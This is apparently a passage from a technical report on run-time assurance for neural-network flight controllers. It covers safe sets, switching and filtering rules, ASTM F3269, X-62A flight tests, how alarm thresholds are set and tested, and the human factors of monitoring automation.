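Larson and colleagues found that the limiter was sometimes "too efficient". With the largest stabilator and canard failures, it occasionally disengaged the network within a few time steps of engagement, or in the middle of a manoeuvre. Most of these disengagements came from the pitch limit. The team avoided them by replacing the simulator's scripted stick movements with recordings of a real pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. This made the simulations more realistic, but how well the limiter worked then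 depended on how the pilot flew. Pilots also had to pull the stick back no faster than the window drifted, which a test pilot can do but a pilot who has to avoid another aircraft may not be able to.

### Deciding when to switch

The F-15 engineers found the limiter's constants by tuning them in a simulator. Run-time assurance can instead derive the moment of intervention from what the backup controller is able to do. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, start from the difference between a state that breaks no rule now and a state from which the aircraft can avoid breaking one later. Let $C$ be the set of states that satisfy every safety constraint. The safe set $S$ is then

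$$S = \{x \in C : \phi_b(t; x) \in C \text{ for all } t \geq 0\}$$

where $\phi_b(t;x)$ is the state that the aircraft reaches if it starts at $x$ and the backup controller flies it for $t$ seconds.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above a floor of 100 metres, and its backup controller can pull up with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared. To stop a descent at $v$ metres per second, the aircraft must start the pull-up at least $v^2/20$ metres above the floor. At 40 metres per second, this is 80 metres. An aircraft descending at that speed 70 metres above the floor has not yet broken the rule, but it is outside the safe set because the backup controller can no longer keep it above the floor. If the backup controller first needs half a second to level the wings, the aircraft descends another 20 metres, so it needs 100 metres instead of 80.

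The switching rule tests the state to which the network's command would lead. If $x$ is the current state, $u_{net}$ the network's command, $u_b$ the backup controller's command and $F$ the model that predicts the next state, the aircraft receives

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{net} & \text{if } F(x, u_{net}) \in S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the aircraft is 83 metres above the floor and descending at 40 metres a second, and the network commands it to keep descending for the next 0.1 seconds. That would take the aircraft to 79 metres, one metre too low for the pull-up, so the rule rejects the command while the aircraft is still high enough to recover.

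If the aircraft starts in the safe set, it stays there, because either the next state passes the test or the backup controller takes over from a state it can handle. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it holds whether the network is fixed or learns online. It does assume that the model is right, that the sensors report the true state and that the backup controller works as predicted.

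For a simple system, as in this example, engineers can calculate the whole safe set before flight and store it as a formula. For an aircraft with many state variables, this is usually too difficult or gives a set much smaller than the true one. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre during flight. It accepts the network's command if the simulated aircraft breaks no constraint and ends in a state it can maintain indefinitely, such as circling at a safe height. This requires only one short simulation at each step, and the monitor can use the latest terrain or weather data. Small errors in the model grow over a long manoeuvre, so a more cautious monitor simulates a range of possible paths, as in reachability analysis, and requires all of them to be safe.

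Hobbs and colleagues point out that with this method the backup controller can be complex, even another neural network, provided that the monitor checks each plan before accepting it. If the backup controller fails to produce a new safe plan, the aircraft follows the last one that passed the check. Engineers must therefore verify the model and the program that checks the plans, rather than the backup controller.

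The best-known system of this kind protects human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

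Its designers set three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a recovery at the wrong moment can cause an accident. The system therefore does not act during landing or aerial refuelling. To decide how late it should act at other times, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should wait until the pilot had less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground.

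### Altering the command instead of replacing it

A switch changes the command abruptly. Close to the edge of the safe set, it may also alternate between the network and the backup controller several times a second, which wears out the actuators. The main alternative is a filter that alters the network's command as little as possible. At every step it solves

$$\min_u \|u - u_{net}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla B(x)\,(f(x) + g(x)u) + \alpha(B(x)) \geq 0$$

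The constraint is the barrier condition described earlier, with $B$ positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the network's command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

For the descending aircraft, $B = 20d - v^2$, where $d$ is the height above the floor. If $u$ is the upward acceleration, $B$ changes at a rate of $2v(u - 10)$. With $\alpha(B) = 0.5B$, the barrier condition becomes

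$$u \geq 10 - \frac{B}{4v}$$

Suppose the aircraft is descending at 40 metres a second and the network commands zero acceleration to hold that speed. The table shows the command the aircraft would receive at different heights.

| Height above the floor | With a switch | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 180 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 140 m | 0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 100 m | 0 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

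The filter is gentler than the switch but begins earlier, at 160 metres, while the switch doesn't intervene until a full pull-up is the only option left. A filter can therefore interfere with more of the flight than a switch, even if it changes each command as little as possible. The designer can delay the filter by choosing a steeper $\alpha$. With $\alpha(B) = 5B$, it would begin at 88 metres, but the pull-up would be almost as abrupt as with a switch.

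The filter also requires more from its designers, who have to find a function $B$ that accounts for the limits of the controls. The flight computer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. If there are several constraints, at least one command must satisfy them all. A filter that has to keep the aircraft away from both the ground and another aircraft may find no such command unless the designers built the two barriers together.

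The F-15's floating limiter combined the two approaches by first limiting the network's command and then switching the network off. But it did not calculate which states were safe, so its protection depended on how well the engineers had tuned it.

### Giving control back to the network

After an intervention, the monitor needs a rule for when to return control to the network. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the condition that caused the switch clears, and latched if the backup controller keeps control until a separate release condition is met. For the descending aircraft, an unlatched system could return control after a fraction of a second, as soon as the pull-up brought the aircraft back inside the safe set. The network would then resume the descent and trigger another pull-up. The F-16's collision-avoidance system avoids this by continuing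 the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A system can also require a person to assess the problem and reset the system.

When to return control to the network depends on what caused the switch. If a sensor briefly gave a wrong reading, the network may be fit to fly again a few seconds later. If an online-learning network has learned harmful weights, it will still have them when it regains control, unless someone has restored a tested set. Learning should probably stop while the backup controller is flying, because the tracking error no longer results from the network's commands.

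An early monitor design for the F-15 reduced the need for full disengagement by responding in two stages. It calculated a cautionary limit and a failure limit for each signal from the signal's recent average and variation. If a signal crossed the cautionary limit during a simulated failure, the monitor cancelled the simulated failure but left the network engaged. If the signal crossed the failure limit, the monitor returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws.

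Napolitano and colleagues tested this design in a simulator with demanding stick movements. The pilot engaged the network's control laws at 15, 30 and 50 seconds, and each time the monitor switched back because the control surfaces were moving too much. At 60 seconds the laws stayed engaged, and at 70 seconds the right stabilator jammed. Five seconds later the monitor cancelled the failure, and soon after it also disengaged the network.

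### When the backup controller cannot fly the aircraft

When this monitor returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws, it also removed the simulated failure, so the backup controller never had to handle it. Real damage cannot be removed in flight, so the backup controller would then have to fly the damaged aircraft that the network was meant to control.

Napolitano and colleagues found a case in which the backup controller could not handle a failure. They simulated six flights with the dynamic-inversion controller, first alone and then with each of three types of neural network. In one flight, the right stabilator jammed at 8 degrees. The controller could not cope alone or with a sigma-pi network, the type that NASA later flew, but it coped with either of the other two networks. A monitor that rejected one of those two would therefore have switched to a controller that could not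 fly the aircraft. This was a single simulated failure without pilot input, but the programme was meant to address failures of this kind.

The difficulty arises because the safe set depends on both the backup controller and the aircraft. Suppose damage halves the pull-up in the earlier example to 5 metres per second squared. At 40 metres a second, the aircraft now needs 160 metres instead of 80 to stop its descent. If the model still describes an undamaged aircraft, both the switch and the filter will act too late. The model-error check described earlier might detect the damage, but switching to the backup controller is no longer certain to help.

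The floating limiter has a related weakness. The engineers set its drift rate to suit the type and size of each failure, which they knew because they had introduced it. During the transition, the roll window drifted at 150 degrees per second squared each second for a stabilator jammed at its normal position, and at 430 for one jammed 4 degrees away. After real damage, another system would have to identify the failure before the limiter could use the right setting.

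A designer can reduce this risk in several ways. The aircraft can carry more than one backup controller, including one designed for common kinds of damage. The monitor can limit the network's commands without disengaging it, which preserves some of the network's help. It can also predict the aircraft's path under the network and under the backup controller and choose the one that keeps more margin, though damage makes both predictions less reliable. The backup controller has to be shown to be safer for each kind of damage. Where that can't be shown, the case for letting the monitor disengage the network is weak.

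### A hazard analysis of a neural wingman

The danger can also come from the connections between the network, the monitor and the people on board. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) looks for such problems in a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash", in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-piloted leader. The test aircraft would be either a Learjet or the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental controllers.

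The design has three layers of protection. A filter changes the network's commands to keep the wingman away from the leader and inside the approved airspace. An envelope monitor checks quantities such as angle of attack, airspeed and load, and gives control to a safety pilot if one of them exceeds its limit. The safety pilot also watches the whole flight and can take over at any time.

The analysts start with losses, such as a death or the destruction of the aircraft, and list the hazards that could lead to them. They then ask whether each signal between two parts of the system could be dangerous if it is wrong or missing, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. They write a requirement for each dangerous case.

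For the filter, Hobbs and colleagues arrived at four groups of requirements:

- It must correct any command that would bring the wingman too close to another aircraft or take it out of the approved airspace.
- Its own manoeuvres must stay within the limits of the structure, the flight envelope and the pilot's body.
- It must act only when necessary.
- If it fails, it must send an error signal that automatically gives control to the safety pilot.

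The analysis also exposed gaps in the design. A filter cannot keep the wingman inside a boundary if the test begins too close to it at too high a speed. Hobbs and colleagues therefore added a check on the starting position that warns the pilot before the new settings reach the filter. They also specified that the boundary may change only while the safety pilot is flying.

The layers can also interfere with each other. Suppose the filter commands a 4 g turn to avoid the leader, but the envelope monitor trips at 3 g. The monitor would disengage the filter mid-turn, and the safety pilot would take over an aircraft on a collision course. The filter's manoeuvres must therefore stay within the envelope monitor's limits, with some margin.

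The network, the filter and the envelope monitor also share a source of error, because all three receive the same reports of the two aircraft's positions. Only the safety pilot has a separate source of information about the distance, because the pilot can see the leader directly. Some rules have no automatic protection. For example, the network is trained to stay out of the leader's jet wash, and the safety pilot decides when a violation has become dangerous.

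The analysis produced requirements for a test that had not taken place. It gives no probabilities, so it can show that a stale position report could cause a collision, but not how often that would happen. The list of hazards also depends on the analysts' experience.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how such a filter could help a neural controller meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the two sections they studied, they found two criteria that engineers could not realistically meet by the usual methods. One requires an evaluation of how the software could contribute to hazards. A proof that the filter enforces its constraints can replace part of that evaluation, but only for the hazards that those constraints prevent. If the filter only prevents collisions, for example, the proof is not evidence that the network won't stall the aircraft.

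### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The main industry standard for this kind of design is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, a standards organisation, published the first version in 2017. The standard is intended for uncrewed aircraft, though parts may also suit crewed ones. It applies to any "complex function" that engineers have not developed by accepted aviation methods, and one appendix describes a neural network that adapts an uncrewed aircraft's flight control.

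The standard divides the protection into four components. An input manager checks incoming data, including whether separate measurements agree with known models of behaviour. A safety monitor checks for misbehaviour by the complex function (here, the neural network) or the aircraft. A switch selects which output the aircraft receives, and one or more recovery functions (backup controllers) supply the alternative. A human may serve as the recovery function. Engineers must develop all four components to the level of rigour that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, while the network may remain unproven.

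ASTM distinguishes the bound that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, even if the monitor acted at its threshold. In the F-15's pitch hardover, the monitor tripped as designed, but by this definition the envelope limits would have failed for any bound below 10.5 g. The designer has to set the threshold far enough inside the bound to allow for the delay and the overshoot.

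The standard also defines coverage as the operating conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can handle it. The F-15 with its stabilator jammed at 8 degrees would fall outside coverage even if the monitor detected the jam immediately, because the backup controller could not fly the aircraft. This definition is especially useful to designers because it rules out safety claims based on detection alone.

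One intended benefit is that engineers can update the network after certification with less new approval work. This is reasonable if the protection assumes nothing about the network, as with the switching rule. But a new network may trigger the backup controller far more often, so an update can make the aircraft worse at its job even if the safety argument still holds. The standard does not cover hardware and software integration, which engineers have to address separately.

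### Learned controllers on the X-62A

Much of learned controllers' flight experience on full-sized aircraft has come from the X-62A, a modified F-16. Its experiments stay within part of the F-16's flight envelope so that a safety pilot has room to recover. If an experimental controller exceeds a limit, the aircraft returns to the ordinary F-16 control laws and the pilot takes control. Unlike a backup controller for a damaged aircraft, the pilot normally takes over an undamaged F-16.

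Trimble, in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, reports that four companies flew their AI agents on the X-62A over 17 hours in December 2022. According to ADBR, the testers had no major problems but noticed some differences from the simulations. The aircraft later flew the first dogfight between an AI agent and a human pilot, according to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-Piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024).

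In a more recent campaign, Lockheed Martin tested an AI agent that evades missiles (The Aviationist, 2026). The campaign also used new algorithms to measure how closely the real flights matched the simulated ones (Defence Industry Europe). This comparison matters for run-time assurance because the switch and the filter both depend on a model's predictions. A large difference in flight would be a reason to widen the margins of the switch and the filter or end the test.

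Two further programmes flew in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards an airborne target. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Even if all 27 succeeded, that is too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten with 95 per cent confidence. The flights show that a learned controller can do the task on a real aircraft, but they are weak evidence that it does so reliably.

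The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to monitoring. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests of improved safety rules that prevent an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. The programme also put an outside company's AI agent on the aircraft. Run-time assurance is most attractive in this situation because the operator may have no access to the agent's training data or weights. To judge how well the rules work, engineers need a record of every intervention and an estimate of what the aircraft would have done without it. If the rules never intervene during a flight, the flight provides almost no evidence of how well they work, though it does provide evidence about the agent.

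## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

Almost every monitor described so far compares a number with a limit. The F-15 team tuned many of its limits in a simulator until the results looked acceptable, but anyone who has to approve a monitor needs to know how often each limit causes false alarms as well as what it detects.

Four measures help in setting thresholds and testing the monitor. The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of dangerous events for which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per flight hour. Some papers give it per check, which makes it look much smaller. The warning time is the time between the alarm and the last moment the backup controller can recover the aircraft. Availability is the share of time the monitor leaves the network in use. In the runway-detection test described earlier,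 the three monitors together rejected 41 per cent of images, so availability was only 59 per cent. Dario and colleagues concluded that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical systems.

### What a threshold trades

Suppose a monitor computes a score, such as the difference between predicted and measured acceleration. In normal flight, the score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After a certain fault, the mean rises by 1 every second until it reaches 4. Five seconds after the fault, the aircraft can no longer recover.

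| Threshold | False alarms, per check | Detection, per check, once the average is 4 | Time left when the average reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 98% | 3 s |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84% | 2 s |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50% | 1 s |

A higher threshold improves availability, but the monitor detects the fault less often and leaves less time to recover. Improving all three at once requires a score that separates normal flight from the fault more clearly.

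Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, measured this trade-off for a simulated Cessna that follows the runway centreline using a camera and a neural network. A second network flags images that are likely to lead the aircraft off the runway. With an ordinary threshold, it caught 98.0 per cent of the dangerous images and judged 94.3 per cent of all images correctly. A stricter threshold gave 99.2 and 89.8 per cent, and a third, adjusted using examples from the test conditions, gave 99.5 and 87.3 per cent. From the first threshold to the third, the share of dangerous images missed fell by three quarters, but the share of all images misjudged more than doubled.

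These figures depend on what counts as dangerous. Chakraborty and colleagues found that some large errors by the first network did no harm because the steering corrected them, while some small errors grew until the aircraft left the runway. They therefore labelled an image as dangerous only if the aircraft would leave the runway from the position where the image was taken. They estimated that finding those positions by simulating a million journeys would take about 70 days, so they used an approximate form of reachability analysis, which took 15 hours.

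### From checks to flight hours

A monitor that makes 50 checks a second makes 180,000 an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the monitor gives

$$180{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.18$$

false alarms an hour, or one every five and a half hours. The highest threshold in the table would give almost six an hour. To reach one in a million, the designer would have to raise it to 4.75, where a single check detects the fully developed fault only 23 per cent of the time.

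In practice, successive checks are rarely independent, because a gust or a reflection lasts for many of them. False positives still average 0.18 an hour, but they arrive in bursts. If every burst lasts one second, or 50 checks, bursts occur only about once every 280 hours. An analyst should therefore count each burst as one alarm.

### Persistence rules

A persistence rule raises an alarm only if the score stays above the threshold for several checks in a row. If each check has a false-alarm probability of 0.001, a monitor without the rule raises 180 false alarms an hour. Requiring three checks in a row lowers the probability to $0.001^3$ if the checks are independent, which reduces the rate to 0.00018 an hour, or one false alarm in about 5,600 hours. The two extra checks delay the alarm by only 0.04 seconds.

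If errors persist, so that each false check has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the 180 false checks an hour come in about 18 bursts. Of these bursts, 81 per cent last at least three checks, so the same rule now leaves about 15 false alarms an hour. To get down to one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the monitor would have to wait for 94 false checks in a row. This adds 1.9 seconds, which is longer than the 0.7 seconds the simulated airplane in the ARCH competition took to leave its safe region.

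A designer should use recorded flights to measure how long false readings last before choosing how long the score must stay above the threshold to trigger the alarm. The monitor may also miss a real fault if the score flickers around the threshold, because each dip resets the counter. A rule such as requiring 8 of the last 10 checks to be above the threshold tolerates a few dips.

### When most alarms are false

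Suppose a network puts the aircraft in danger once in 10,000 hours. The monitor detects 99 per cent of these events and gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours, which sounds excellent. In 10,000 hours it gives an average of 0.99 real alarms and 10 false ones, so the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 10} \approx 9\%$$

Perfect detection would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because almost all alarms come from the long periods when nothing is wrong. Cutting false alarms to one per 10,000 hours would raise that share to about half. At the earlier rate of 0.18 false alarms an hour, only about one alarm in 1,800 would be real.

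If 9 per cent of alarms are real, the monitor raises about ten false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable for an automatic switch if a needless intervention does little harm, but a pilot who sees that many false alarms may stop trusting the monitor.

### A combined risk model

To choose between thresholds, a designer can add up the accidents that remain. If $r$ is the number of accidents per flight hour, a simple model is

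$$r = \lambda\,[(1-D) + D(1-R)] + Fq$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous network failures, $D$ is the probability that the monitor detects one in time, and $R$ is the probability that the backup controller then recovers the aircraft. $F$ is the rate of needless interventions, and $q$ is the probability that one of them causes an accident. The model assumes that every dangerous failure ends in an accident unless the backup controller recovers the aircraft.

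Suppose the network fails dangerously 100 times per million flight hours, the backup controller recovers the aircraft in 98 per cent of detected cases, and one in 1,000 needless interventions causes an accident. The table compares accidents per million flight hours at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarms per 1,000 hours | Undetected failures | Failed recoveries | Needless interventions | Total |
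|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 95% | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| medium | 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| low | 99.9% | 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

All three monitors lead to far fewer accidents than the 100 that occur without one, but the most sensitive monitor is the worst of the three. It would be the best if needless interventions were a hundred times less dangerous. The best sensitivity can differ between phases of flight, since an unexpected change of controller is more dangerous just above the runway than at 20,000 feet.

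Failed recoveries are easy to overlook when testing a monitor. The detector for the taxiing Cessna caught about 99 per cent of the dangerous images, but when its alarms triggered a backup that slowed the aircraft, the share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway fell only from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. One reason may be that each alarm reduced the speed by just 0.01 metres a second. At 25 images a second, stopping from 5 metres a second would take 20 seconds and 50 metres, even with an alarm on every image.

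The model's accuracy depends on its inputs, and $\lambda$ is especially hard to estimate. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) list two of these inputs as open questions: how to quantify a network's failure probability and how to detect its failures at run time. A designer should therefore try a range of values and check whether the preferred threshold changes.

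### Shared failures

The model also applies a single detection rate to every failure. Suppose 5 of the 100 failures come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, so the monitor detects none of them. With the medium threshold, the number of undetected failures rises from 1.0 to almost 6, and the total from 4.0 to 8.8. Even if the monitor detected every other failure, those five accidents would remain.

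If the monitor and the backup controller rely on the same model of the aircraft, an error in that model can weaken detection and recovery at the same time. Suppose that 5 of the 100 failures involve damage that makes the model wrong. If the monitor detects half of these failures and the backup controller recovers from half of those it takes over, 3.75 of the 5 end in accidents. The independent figures would have given 0.15.

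An ensemble may not help. Chakraborty and colleagues tried one with five versions of their taxiing network, and in some states all five gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

The same weakness could affect the hypothetical system that Paul and colleagues analysed, which uses three cameras and three networks to help an aircraft align with the runway after touchdown. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three outputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. This rule would catch networks that fail in different ways, but darkness affects all three cameras at once. The network in their example had a squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions. If the three networks were trained on the same images, they could make similar errors at night and never disagree enough to trigger the announcement. A different kind of measurement, such as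 satellite position, would be a better check than a fourth camera.

### NASA's centreline tracking study

A series of NASA papers shows how engineers can derive a monitor's limits from simulation. The system in these papers steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from images from a wing-mounted camera. A conventional controller, not the network, then uses these estimates to steer the front wheel. Because the controller evens out brief errors, the monitor can wait longer before raising an alarm than it could in flight.

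The engineers ran the system in the X-Plane flight simulator. Each run along the runway takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of ten values for each of five conditions would take 100,000 runs, or 208 days on one simulator. A statistical tool called SYSAI reduces the number of runs. It learns to predict how far the aircraft will stray and uses those predictions to choose the next run likely to be most informative, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe results.

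He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), first examined the safety limit. When they allowed the aircraft to stray 30 feet from the centreline, almost no runs succeeded. At 40 feet about half did, and at 50 feet all did. The system was the same throughout, so a success rate means little unless the limit comes from the width of the runway. Runs that started to the left of the centreline went better than those that started to the right. With the 40-foot limit, they used SYSAI to map the starting positions and headings that led to safe runs, and the monitor can check whether the aircraft starts inside that region.

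The success rate also depended on the time of day. The engineers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. Earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway and caused the network to make errors. This led to a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The rule looks too permissive, because the 2022 paper found that success fell sharply after about 1 p.m., and He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, put the drop after 2 p.m. Clock time is also a poor substitute for the sun's position, which at any given hour varies with the season. The rule might not suit other networks either, since the one that Chakraborty and colleagues tested performed well despite the aircraft's shadow.

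Dirt on the lens needed a more detailed rule. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues moved a black square around each image. In most positions it made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel even a small square could badly affect the steering. The monitor therefore compares the position of the dirt with a map of the sensitive areas, calculates a risk value and checks whether the risk persists, because reacting to every speck would cause many false alarms.

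### Rules in temporal logic

The monitor that checks these rules is R2U2, short for Realizable, Responsive and Unobtrusive Unit. It uses temporal logic, which adds statements about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". One of its rules is

$$\neg H_{[10\,\mathrm{s}]}\,(cte > \theta \;\wedge\; he > 0)$$

where $cte$ is the distance to the right of the centreline, $\theta$ is a limit, and $he$ is positive when the nose points to the right. $H_{[10\,\mathrm{s}]}$ means "without a break for the last 10 seconds", and $\neg$ means "not". In words, the aircraft must not spend 10 seconds near the right edge while pointing further right. R2U2 reads the signals once a second, turns each comparison into true or false, and reports a violation when both have stayed true for the full 10 seconds. A switch can then select another controller.

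He and Schumann list 28 rules, covering the aircraft, the network, the surroundings and camera faults. Most of the limits appear only as symbols, but the papers give numbers for several:

| What the monitor checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| heading error above 10 degrees | must fall to 8 degrees within 9 seconds |
| network's heading output outside ±10 degrees | tolerated for less than 2 seconds |
| brief outliers in the network's output | no more than 3 in 20 seconds |
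| time to reach the end of the runway | 4 to 5 minutes |

The first rule uses two limits so that an error hovering around 10 degrees does not keep starting and ending the violation. However, an aircraft can move too far sideways during the rule's long wait before an alarm. At the permitted top speed of 5 metres a second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees to the right moves 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds. If it was already 3.6 metres to the right of the centreline, it would cross the 40-foot (12.2-metre) safety limit before the alarm. The monitor therefore also needs a limit on position, with a margin for this movement.

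When a rule fails, the monitor can switch to another neural network. The engineers had two networks, one that performed better overall but was sensitive to dirt in certain places, and a second that was less accurate but coped better with dirt. If neither is suitable, the monitor selects a conventional backup or stops the aircraft. To prevent rapid switching, one example in the 2023 version of He and Schumann's paper switches to the second network only if the image has stayed foggy for 10 seconds and that network has not been active in the previous 20 seconds. Neither network would work if the camera failed, so the last backup needs another source of information.

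Writing a rule in logic makes it precise but not necessarily correct. In He and Schumann's list, one rule is described as switching to the first network when that network is already active, but its formula refers to the second. Reviewers need to compare every formula with its intended meaning.

The study shows how to derive rules from simulations, but not how well the rules work. He and Schumann report no detection or false-alarm rate for the finished monitor, and they ran all of the experiments in simulation. R2U2 itself has had more practical use. According to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), engineers have integrated both R2U2 and a similar tool, Copilot, into an aircraft. R2U2 can also run on a programmable chip, which leaves the flight computer free for other work.

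### Tests for the monitor

Before anyone relies on a monitor, engineers should test it with injected faults, replayed flights and kinds of failure its designers have not seen. They should also measure its timing on the flight computer and find out what happens when the monitor itself fails.

Engineers inject faults to measure the monitor's detection rate and warning time. They vary the size, starting time and duration of each fault, and include mild faults that the network can handle to measure how often the monitor intervenes needlessly. To show a detection rate of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor must catch 299 faults without a miss, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. These must be 299 separate trials, not 299 moments from one run. Engineers also have to check why each run failed. When He, Yu and colleagues varied the camera's brightness and contrast,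 most of the failed runs veered left and off the runway, but one run was counted as a failure because the aircraft had run out of fuel at the start.

Recordings of ordinary flights are the best source for the false-alarm rate. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a monitor for an unmanned aircraft. Engineers could check the monitor's rules against recorded data before building them into hardware. Showing that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of recordings with no false alarms, by the same calculation as for test flights. Engineers must not use the same recordings for this test that they used to tune the thresholds. Replaying a recording cannot show what would happen after the monitor intervenes, because the recorded aircraft does not respond to the intervention.

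Engineers should test the monitor on unseen failures by holding back whole kinds of fault or whole locations from the training data. Chakraborty and colleagues trained their detector on three runways, in the morning and at night, then tested it in the evening and on two further runways. They had set the threshold to catch 99.5 per cent of dangerous images under familiar conditions. At Newark in clear weather it caught 98.1 per cent, so it missed almost four times as many dangerous images as intended. In San Francisco it caught 99.9 per cent, but its overall accuracy fell to about 71 per cent. It also did badly on images where yellow runway lines caused the steering network to make errors, because none of the training runways had yellow lines.

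Engineers have to test the monitor's timing on the computer that will fly. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a safety filter that takes about 0.032 seconds per step on a desktop computer in a similar taxiing task. That is too slow for 50 checks a second, because each check would have only 0.02 seconds. The Cessna's detector and backup reduced its control rate from 33 to 25 updates a second, which Chakraborty and colleagues considered acceptable for taxiing. Engineers should measure the slowest case as well as the average, with all the flight computer's other programs running.

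Finally, engineers should test what happens when the monitor stops, its output freezes or it receives old data. A monitor that fails by raising an alarm causes a needless intervention that the crew will notice, but one that fails silently leaves the aircraft unprotected until somebody checks it. If a monitor fails silently once in 10,000 hours on average and the crew tests it every 100 hours, it is out of action for about 0.5 per cent of the time. For the medium threshold in the risk model, this would raise the number of undetected failures by about half. Testing before every two-hour flight would reduce the time out of action to 0.01 per cent. A regular signal from the monitor to an independent timer can reveal a complete stop within a fraction of a second, but a monitor can keep sending that signal while it compares the wrong numbers. The test before flight should therefore feed the monitor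 a false dangerous reading and confirm that the alarm reaches the switch.

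## Designing the monitor for pilots and test engineers

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act within technical systems. A monitor that detects every fault in time can still fail if the pilot ignores its alarm, or takes the controls without knowing what went wrong. Human factors can also help engineers judge the network itself, because aviation has a century of experience with human pilots, whom nobody can fully verify either.

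### Watching for rare failures

The pilot should not be the only protection against a fault that software can detect, because people are unreliable at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second, and to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. A pilot who watches a neural controller has much the same task, except that the failures should be far rarer.

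Pilots are probably better at noticing a misbehaving controller in flight tests than they would be in service. A safety pilot on the X-62A knows that the controller is experimental and expects it to misbehave, but a pilot on the three-hundredth uneventful flight of an aircraft in service will be less alert.

People also check automation less when it usually works. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed 33 per cent of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82 per cent when its reliability kept switching between high and low. To keep pilots attentive, instructors should train them in a simulator with a monitor that sometimes fails, since nobody would make the monitor unreliable in flight.

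Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian. US investigators named the human supervisor's overreliance on the automation as a major factor and recommended that manufacturers monitor whether drivers are paying attention.

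### Alarms that people stop believing

False alarms have the opposite effect. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared two warning aids that students used during a simulated flying task. Each aid was right 60 per cent of the time. One caught every fault but raised an alarm in 80 per cent of cases without a fault. The other never gave a false alarm but caught only 20 per cent of the faults.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, calculated how much each aid changed performance compared with no aid. With the aid that gave false alarms, students did more than two standard deviations worse on both measures. With the aid that missed faults, they did one standard deviation worse on one measure and slightly better on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

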